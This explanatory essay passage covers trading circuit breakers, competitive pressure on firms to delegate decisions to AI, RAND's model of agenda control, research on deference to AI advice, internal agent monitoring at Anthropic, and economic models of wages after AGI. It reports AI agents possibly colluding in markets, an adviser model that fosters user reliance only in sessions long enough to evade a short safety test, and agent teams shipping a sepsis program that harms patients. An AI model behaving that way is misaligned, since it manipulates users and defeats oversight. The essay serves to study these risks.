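A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move by a set amount. The exchange decides beforehand what to measure, how large a move triggers a pause and how long the pause lasts, so noticing the move and deciding what to do take almost no time.

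US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. By May 2010 these halted all share trading if the Dow fell by 10, 20 or 30 per cent in a day. On 6 May the Dow was down a little over 9 per cent at its lowest, which did not trigger them. On 20 May the SEC's chair reported that the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for individual stocks. The exchanges introduced it that summer for any large stock that moved 10 per cent in five minutes.

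From 2013 a system called limit up-limit down replaced these pauses. Exchanges now block trades outside a moving band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The old pauses took effect only after somebody had traded at a bad price, whereas the band prevents the trade. In the same year the exchanges tightened the market-wide triggers to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Western economies.

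Price limits do not catch every fault. Knight's router already kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the best quoted price, but this limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, such as the 212 orders, and it would not have blocked faulty orders in stocks whose prices moved less than that. Knight's problem was the number of shares, and the market access rule also requires limits on a firm's total exposure to catch problems of this kind.

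### What regulators say about AI trading

The fund's algorithm in 2010 followed a rule that investigators could read afterwards. An AI agent built on a language model has no comparable rule to read, and officials have become more worried about such agents in the past two years. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole British financial system, published a paper on AI. According to CMS's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the paper covered the use of AI in trading and in banks' core decisions, the risks of relying on AI suppliers, and cyber threats. That October Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

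In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Members of Parliament accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, and it replied that it was already running simulations (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By November Hall was warning that trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

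In June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Breeden's main concern about trading was that agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and so deepen a market fall. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations meant to show which features of an agent's design lead to such herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across a whole market, and said that having a person check every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

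Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents moving money for ordinary bank customers, with their full permission, could speed up a bank run beyond what the usual safeguards can handle, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The article also reports that 87 per cent of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk, but many of them were thinking of cyberattacks or a fall in AI companies' shares.

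All of these are warnings about what could happen. Language models take seconds to answer, while high-frequency trading programs act in microseconds. For now, the speed of any one agent is less of a worry than the chance that thousands of similar agents will reach the same conclusion within the same minute.

### Thermostats and brakes

Fast machines need not end up ruling people, because people can set their limits in advance. A thermostat may turn on the boiler at three in the morning, but people chose the temperature. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply many times a second, faster than any driver's foot could, but engineers decided beforehand how far a wheel may slip. The exchange's five-second pause and price bands work in the same way, with machines quickly applying limits that people had time to consider. Knight's failure supports this view, since a ceiling on the firm's total position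 would have stopped the router even though nobody had foreseen the fault.

The reply fails when people cannot specify the right limit in advance. It is easy to set a limit for an anti-lock brake, because sensors can measure wheel slip and everyone agrees that a skid is bad. The fund company's limit on 6 May, 9 per cent of volume, sounds cautious, but volume turned out to be a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. No sensor at Andon Market can measure whether a staff schedule is fair. Limits on each firm may also fail to protect the whole market. If the agents of a hundred funds each sell a modest amount at the same moment, every fund may stay within its limit while the price collapses. Loss limits can make this worse, because a firm that hits its limit stops trading, which leaves one fewer buyer.

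The reply also fails when stopping costs more than going on. Suppose halting the program in the example above would cost its owner $50 million in lost customers. With losses of $100,000 a second, a halt pays off only if the fault would otherwise last more than 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. A manager cannot know in advance how long the fault would last, so she hesitates and takes longer to decide. A similar concern may have delayed Knight, whose customers relied on its router, though the SEC put more weight on the missing procedures.

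Stock exchanges are relatively easy to pause. They already close every night and weekend, so a 15-minute halt does little harm compared with a crash. When a car's anti-lock system fails, the ordinary brakes still work. A hospital or an electricity grid may have no such fallback if its staff can no longer do the software's work by hand. Its managers could notice a fault in time and have the authority to switch the system off, yet still have good reason to leave it running.

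## Why organisations hand decisions to machines

A hospital that cannot run without its software came to depend on it by delegating decisions, usually one at a time and for good reasons. Software costs less than a clerk and works through the night. Sometimes delegation is the point of the service, since a driverless taxi would be useless to a passenger who had to approve every turn. Competition can also push firms to delegate more than they would if they could all decide together.

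### A game for two firms

Suppose two delivery companies compete for the same customers. Each can have a person approve its prices and routes or let software decide alone. The table shows one company's yearly profit in millions, using invented numbers.

| | Rival keeps sign-off | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps sign-off | 10 | 4 |
| Company delegates | 14 | 7 |

If the rival keeps its human sign-off, delegating earns the company 14 instead of 10, because faster quotes win customers. If the rival has delegated too, delegating earns the company 7 instead of 4. The company therefore earns more by delegating, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both delegate and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept human sign-off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

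The most debatable figure in the table is the 7 that each company earns when both delegate. A company that delegates alone gains by taking its rival's customers, but that gain disappears once both have the same software. Both are then left with errors a person would have caught and with shared risks, such as a fault at one software supplier that stops both fleets at the same time. If the software were reliable enough for both companies to earn 12, delegating would benefit both and there would be no dilemma. The table also leaves out customers, who may gain from lower prices even when the companies lose.

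Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled an electrical grid and found a similar effect. AI could make the grid less efficient if enough players used it, if nothing limited their actions, and if clearly inefficient decisions were possible. Rules can limit players' actions, much as price bands do on a stock exchange.

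Vinge used a competition argument like this one to predict that bans on advanced AI would fail, but in the same game a rule can change the outcome. Suppose a law makes companies liable for what their software decides without sign-off, and this liability costs a company that delegates a fixed amount every year. If the amount is 5, a company that delegates earns 9 against a rival that keeps sign-off and 2 against one that delegates, so keeping sign-off earns more in both cases. The same is true for any amount above 4. Both companies then keep sign-off and earn 10, without paying the liability cost.

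A smaller charge may do little good. If it is below 3, both companies still delegate, and a charge of 2 leaves them with 5 each, though the people harmed by errors may get compensation. Between 3 and 4, one company delegates and the other does not. At 3.5, for example, a company earns 10.5 by delegating against a rival that keeps staff sign-off, but only 3.5 against one that delegates, which is less than the 4 it would earn by keeping sign-off.

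In practice, liability depends on accidents that may never happen. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a claim for 500 million costs a company 5 million a year on average, enough to make handing the decision to a machine unprofitable. But a company worth 100 million can lose no more than that, so the same risk costs its owners only about 1 million a year, and they hand the decision over. A law requiring insurance against the full claim would remove this difference.

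Companies that compete for many years might restrain each other without a law. Suppose each keeps sign-off until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. The first to break ranks earns 14 for one year and 7 a year afterwards, instead of 10 every year. If a company values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's, restraint pays when

10 ≥ 14(1 − *d*) + 7*d*, that is, when *d* ≥ 4/7.

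A fraction of 4/7 corresponds to an interest rate of 75 per cent, so most companies are patient enough. But each has to notice when the other delegates, and a quote for a parcel looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

### Three ways to lose a decision

An organisation can delegate a decision to software without handing it over entirely. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, distinguish three ways people lose influence over collective decisions. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the matter.

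If a committee of five people approves loans by majority vote, any three members can decide a case. There are therefore ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans.

Moon and Boudreaux call the first route human disenfranchisement, in which automation removes people from the decision. If the bank uses automation to cut two seats, leaving a committee of three, two people can settle a case.

The second route is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become voting members of the group. If two programs replace two of the five members, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. If both programs run on the same model and always agree, they need only one person's vote for a majority, and the people can overrule them only if all three agree. If a third program replaces another person, the programs can form a majority without any human votes.

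The third route is agenda control, in which the AI has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who do. All five committee members keep their seats and votes, but the software decides which applications they see and which terms they can choose from.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That alone would not show that anything had gone wrong, because a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors. Membership data are therefore essential, and would also show whether the remaining coalition consisted of machines or of a few owners.

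Agenda control can be as strong as a dictator's vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a setter who has no vote but makes a proposal in each of several rounds. Voters choose by majority between each proposal and the current default, and the winner of the final round takes effect.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are choosing a supplier. Their current supplier is C. Ana ranks the options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Their purchasing software makes proposals in two rounds and is set to favour A, then B, then C. A would lose to C in a direct vote, because Ben and Cleo prefer C, so the software proposes B first.

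1. If B wins the first round, the software will propose A next, and A will beat B with the votes of Ana and Cleo.
2. If B loses the first round, the software will propose it again, and B will beat C with the votes of Ana and Ben.
3. The first vote is therefore really a choice between ending up with A and ending up with B. Ana and Cleo prefer A, so they vote for B now.

The firm ends up with A, although two of its three managers would rather have stayed with C. Nobody lied to them, and they foresaw every step. The method works only for some patterns of majority preference. For example, if most of the managers preferred C to each alternative, no proposal could replace it. The method also fails if managers can make their own proposals.

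Real software might influence people's decisions more easily, because it can leave options out. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), RAND's Boudreaux says the excluded options "are just not there anymore", so people would not know about them. At Andon Market, a person influenced the software instead, by asking a leading question that shaped its recommendation.

### How often people say no

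Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He emphasises trends in these measures more than any single handover.

A falling override rate is the easiest of these signs to measure, but it can mean either that the program has improved or that its users have become less alert. Suppose a program gives bad advice in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch 80 per cent of the bad advice, so that they override it in 8 per cent of all cases. Later the rate falls to 1.6 per cent. The program may now give bad advice in only 2 per cent of cases, with users as alert as before, which leaves uncaught errors in 0.4 per cent of all decisions. Or the program may be no better and its users may now catch only 16 per cent of its mistakes, which leaves uncaught errors in 8.4 per cent. A firm could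 tell which has happened by slipping known errors into the advice and counting how many its staff catch.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs code. Researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour in the judgement calls, and the analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agreement can't come from the agent having the better answer each time. Such calls often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent need not have been a mistake. But much of the judgement in the finished work came from the software, even though a person had the final say.

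### Advice that people come to rely on

There is also evidence of deference outside work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations. A stronger one rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. An example of the last is a user sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

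Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. These ratings measure risk, and signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message, were rarer, at 0.048 per cent for false beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Those are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels.

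So most people don't usually let a chatbot run their lives, and the rate is lowest in the kind of work that firms delegate most. More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe ratings. An AI company that trains its models on such votes, or competes for the people who cast them, has a commercial reason to sell an assistant that makes more of their decisions. This adds a second race, between the suppliers of the software. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe ratings became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not determine why.

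Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled how reliance could grow even if software can only give advice. In the model, reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes from round to round:

next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, again as an illustration, someone who starts by ignoring the advice follows it about 60 per cent of the time after ten rounds, and this share levels off at about 83 per cent. If the messages then stop encouraging reliance, the share halves in about 34 rounds.

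Oberman then worked out which messages would win an adviser the most approval, counted round by round. Encouraging reliance gives up some approval early to gain more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. A 15-round safety test would therefore not detect software that encourages reliance only in longer sessions. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither restores control already lost.

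The threshold of 16 is specific to the example and is not an estimate for any particular chatbot. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as a good manager does with a consultant's advice. Firms could encourage this by having staff write down their own view before they ask the software, which is how Boudreaux says he tries to use AI.

### How much authority AI has at work

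Software developers have gone furthest in delegating to AI agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at 9 per cent against 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems.

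TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports human oversight on 87 per cent of simple tasks but 67 per cent of complex ones, such as writing a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a processor. A complex task may have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and mistakes in it are also the hardest to spot afterwards.

AI companies use their own agents heavily, so they show what delegation may later look like elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per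 cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and was fully autonomous on none of it.

The 26 per cent figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI-generated work also carries risks. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In this case, competition both encourages delegation and makes it harder to observe.

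In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged some 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two records in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so a person sees roughly one record in one to two million through this process. The engineers who set the agents their tasks see much more of the work, but they also have the strongest reason to hurry. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck at the company by June 2026. When everything else speeds up, the last human check becomes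 the slowest part of the process, and so the most tempting to remove.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

A firm might hope to replace human checks with agents that check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The typical team had an AI project manager and eight AI programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

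The agents were told to produce a program that caught at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445. A budget of $1,000 a patient would pay for treating only 14. The agents therefore had to choose how many lives to trade for savings, and the researchers measured that choice.

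With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, and 5 points or less with the two weakest. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

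The researchers explain the sepsis gap mainly by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. Adjusting for these three behaviours cut the single agent's average lead from 24 points to 4. The explanation fits the recommender less well, because the same behaviours consistently accounted for that gap with only one model.

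Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, meaning one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Liability does something similar between firms by making clear who has to care about the result. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, without human teams for comparison, and people in groups also leave problems to one another. Still, a firm that removes its human reviewers and adds more agents may lose more checking than it expects.

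### What slows the race

Outside software, firms have been slow to delegate to AI agents. About half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface in early 2026 were for software engineering, TechRadar reports, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for a few per cent. Competition in those industries was evidently not forcing all firms to adopt agents at once. One reason for the slow uptake is that agents still fail at long tasks. Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude's success rate fell as tasks grew longer. It also describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, firms could quickly delegate more without any new technology, once a few showed that it was profitable.

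The law can also require a person to take part in a decision. European Union data protection rules restrict decisions that software makes alone when these seriously affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In the two-firm game, a rule like this works as a charge on delegating. But a signature may be enough to satisfy it. A clerk who signs 500 loan refusals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and given the results with the analysts, she would probably overturn few. She would still count as a member of every decisive coalition, so even the RAND metrics could show no problem. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which is harder to fake than a signature.

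Some customers will pay more to deal with a person. Suppose enough of them switch companies that a company earns 8 instead of 4 when it is the only one to keep human sign-off. If its rival delegates, it now earns more by keeping its staff (8) than by delegating too (7). If its rival keeps sign-off, it still earns more by delegating, so the market settles with one company of each kind. This protects human judgement only where customers can tell whether a person is involved and can afford to pay for one. A shopper may notice that nobody is at the till, but she can't see whether a person set the price.

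Firms may also gain by keeping judgement in-house. A company that rents the same model as its rivals will tend to make the same decisions as they do, while one with unusually good staff has something they cannot buy. Suppose two rival companies each earn 10 when both keep their dispatchers, who are so good that a company would earn only 8 if it alone delegated. Neither then has a reason to delegate first, and their agreement not to delegate holds without a law as long as the model remains worse than the staff. But if one company delegates anyway, perhaps because a new owner wants to cut costs, the other earns 4 by holding out and 7 by following. And if a better model raises the lone delegator's profit from 8 to 11, both companies are back in the original race, even though their staff are as good as before.

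## Income when machines can do human work

A dispatcher who loses her job to routing software keeps some economic power as long as another employer wants her work. She can refuse bad terms, alone or in a strike, and she can choose where to spend her pay. In the United States, pay for work amounts to about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending to about 70 per cent, so pay could cover at most about 86 per cent of consumer spending, even if workers paid no tax and saved nothing. Dividends, rents, pensions and state benefits cover the rest, and taxes on wages fund many of the benefits. If production came to need little human work, as in the fourth step of the scenario, people would lose influence both as workers and as customers.

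### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if machines could do all useful work. He is an economist at Yale University and also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute that goes into the same work, and α is the compute a machine needs to replace one person. If replacing a bookkeeper takes 10 units of compute, then 5 bookkeepers and 200 units of compute do the work of 25 bookkeepers.

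While no program can do a job, α is infinite and people do all of that work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that compute grows without limit. A finite α can still be very large, so a machine able to do a job may cost too much to use. For physical work, he counts the energy that robots need as part of compute. He also thinks that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked that touch.

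He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to increase for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, either output stops rising or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, doing research, policing and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount, at a modest price, while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and the work of judges. The examples are only illustrative, but decision making stands out because it is how people direct resources.

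Restrepo concludes that machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though some people may go on doing it alongside them. If people kept one kind to themselves, machines would produce more and more of everything else, the human work would hold back growth, and an extra unit of compute would be worth most in the job people had kept.

Some economists reply that people and machines will always gain by trading, because each has a comparative advantage in something, meaning it can produce that thing by giving up relatively little else. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, accepts this but points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people will gain. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

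### A hundred workers and two tasks

The results are easier to see in a small invented economy that fits the model. Its 100 workers deliver parcels, which takes planning and carrying, and its output is the square root of the product of the two. Machines need 1 unit of compute to plan as much as one worker. They need 4 units to carry as much, because carrying takes robots. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

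| Compute | What machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 400 | Planning | 200 | 1 | 50% | 29% |
| 1,600 | Planning | 400 | 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 1,600 | Planning and carrying | 500 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 40,000 | Planning and carrying | 10,100 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

While machines can only plan, more compute makes the carriers more valuable, so wages rise along with output. This is roughly how machines have raised pay in the past. Once machines can also carry, output becomes a sum:

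output = compute ÷ 4 + number of workers

Compute and labour no longer multiply each other, so extra compute does not raise a worker's wage. Restrepo shows that the same change happens in any economy that meets his assumptions. A carrier now saves her employer 4 units of compute, each of which would produce a quarter of a unit of output elsewhere, so no employer will pay her more than 1 unit of output. Her wage therefore cannot exceed the value of the compute that could replace her.

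Wages are also capped in supplementary jobs that have not been automated. If a machine needed 8 units of compute to replace a musician, building the machine would be profitable as soon as musicians earned more than 2. Musicians keep their jobs only because their wages are below that level.

The last column shows what workers could win by striking. When machines can only plan, a strike by half the workers costs the economy 29 per cent of its output, which is a good reason to negotiate. In the bottom row, the same strike costs 0.5 per cent.

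Wages fall abruptly in the fourth row because compute was already plentiful when the carrying software arrived. If the software had existed from the start, robots would have been too expensive to use until compute reached 400, and the wage would have risen to 1 and stayed there. Restrepo calls the first path algorithm-binding and the second compute-binding, after the ingredient in short supply. On the algorithm-binding path, people doing work that machines cannot yet do may earn large premiums for a while and then suddenly lose them.

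He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they would in an economy with no compute, because they could always withdraw and produce things the old way. In the table, the final wage of 1 is double the wage in the first row. But today's workers are closer to the third row, and they would lose half their pay. Withdrawing wouldn't help them, because they would have to rent planning computers at the going price, which would again leave them with a wage of 1.

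In *Discussion*, a published reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, because wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

Workers could still get richer every year in a growing economy. When Restrepo extends the model to let machines do research, better technology raises the value of everyone's work. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and new ideas become harder to find at a certain rate (β = 2 in his equations), technology and wages both grow by 5 per cent a year while output grows by 15 per cent. This would be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even their basic needs, would also require something else,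 such as rising prices for food or land.

### How near the limit is

Once machines do all the kinds of bottleneck work, labour's share of income can be no larger than

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the compute it would take to replace everybody. In the parcel economy, this comes to 400 ÷ 2,000, or 20 per cent, in the fourth row.

Restrepo uses estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ flops and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ flops. This puts the ceiling on labour's share above 99.9 per cent, so it does not constrain that share in practice. Machines' total compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that of people, which would lower the ceiling to 50 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most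 jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ flops for all human brains combined, which would mean that machines overtook humanity long ago, but Restrepo's figure is for a single brain.

The machine figure is already out of date. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ flops, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²² flops, and 9 to 19 doublings remain. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it kept tripling every year, machines would match the human figure between late 2031 and early 2038.

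That pace may be hard to keep up. The Decoder reports that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City uses. Matching even the lower estimate of human compute would take about 530 times as many chips, which would need over 5,000 gigawatts. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 on average. Chips would have to become much more efficient, but Thompson and colleagues note that yearly gains in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

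Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Such progress lowers α, and with it the compute needed to replace a person. The brain's flops are only a rough proxy for that amount. If software could do a person's work with a thousandth of the brain's computing, the crossing point would be ten doublings nearer, and on the lower estimate machines would already have passed it.

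The result describes an economy in which machines can do every kind of work and compute has grown enormously, and it gives no date for either. In the basic model, output ends up growing as fast as compute, so comparing the two growth rates is a simple check on whether the economy is close to that state. In 2025 the world's AI compute tripled, while the output of American businesses outside farming grew by 2.7 per cent.

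Firms may wait a long time to use machines that can do a job. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year.

### Wages could fall earlier

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages can collapse while some work still needs people. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to perform them, and assume that automation proceeds from the tasks that need the least compute to those that need the most.

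Suppose there are 110 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and each machine does as much as one worker on any task it can do. If machines can do 55 of the tasks, each of those gets about 18 machines, and each of the other 55 gets about 2 workers. Workers are scarce, so they are well paid. If machines can do 100 tasks, each of those gets 10 machines, and each of the other 10 gets 10 workers. Workers are then no scarcer than machines and earn no more than a machine does, even though machines still can't do the last 10 tasks. Korinek and Suh calculate that, with this ratio of machines to workers and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

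After the drop, wages equal those in an economy with no automation, so Korinek and Suh's result is consistent with Restrepo's proof. In both models, a worker can be much poorer than she was five years earlier but no poorer than her ancestors were before machines.

More saving can prevent the drop in wages, because it pays for more machines, which make people scarce again in the tasks only they can do. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

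| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows by 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
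| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but a long tail still needs people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The years depend on assumptions about saving and how quickly machines wear out, so they are not forecasts. The last scenario is the most useful for policy, because a government might mistake the collapse in wages for a permanent change and give up on wages just before they recovered. It could also wait for a recovery that never came.

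Customers might also insist on human workers. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle as humans. They also note that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. If people who could afford a human nurse always wanted one, nursing would be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. The price of nursing would keep rising, and labour's share of income would not fall to zero. Korinek and Suh find that society could produce a similar effect by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

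Korinek expects many of these preferences to fade as younger customers get used to machines. He also describes a stage in which doctors, lawyers and financial advisers act as a "human veneer", passing on what an AI system has concluded. A doctor in that position keeps her income but no longer makes the decisions, so even a high labour share would not prove that people were still in control.

### Who could still spend

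People can have an income without wages. In the last row of the parcel economy, machines earn 10,000 and the workers earn 100 between them. If the workers own no machines, they can buy only about 1 per cent of what the economy produces. If the state taxes away a tenth of the machines' earnings and shares it out, each worker gets 10 on top of a wage of 1, and together they can buy about 11 per cent. The workers would have the same income if they owned a tenth of the machines.

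Korinek argues that a small part of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers whose pay falls, so nobody would have to end up worse off. Restrepo mentions both a universal income and treating compute as a public resource, like land, whose returns everyone shares. The two differ in how easily people could lose the income. A later government can cut a payment, whereas a shareholder keeps the dividend until she sells the share or the firm stops paying, provided that owners keep control of what they own.

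Of every $100 of US GDP, workers now receive about $60 and consumers spend about $70, so at least $10 of that spending has to come from sources other than wages. If workers received $20 of every $100 and consumer spending stayed the same, at least $50 would have to come from ownership or the state.

Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Millions of people own part of these companies through pension funds, but many others have no stake. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, says that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets and that AI threatens to widen the gap. BlackRock would profit if more people invested, though the figure may still be right.

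Redistribution is harder between countries. A government can tax the winners at home, but Korinek points out that no established institution does so on a large scale across borders. A country that depends on exporting the products of cheap labour could lose wages to data centres it cannot tax.

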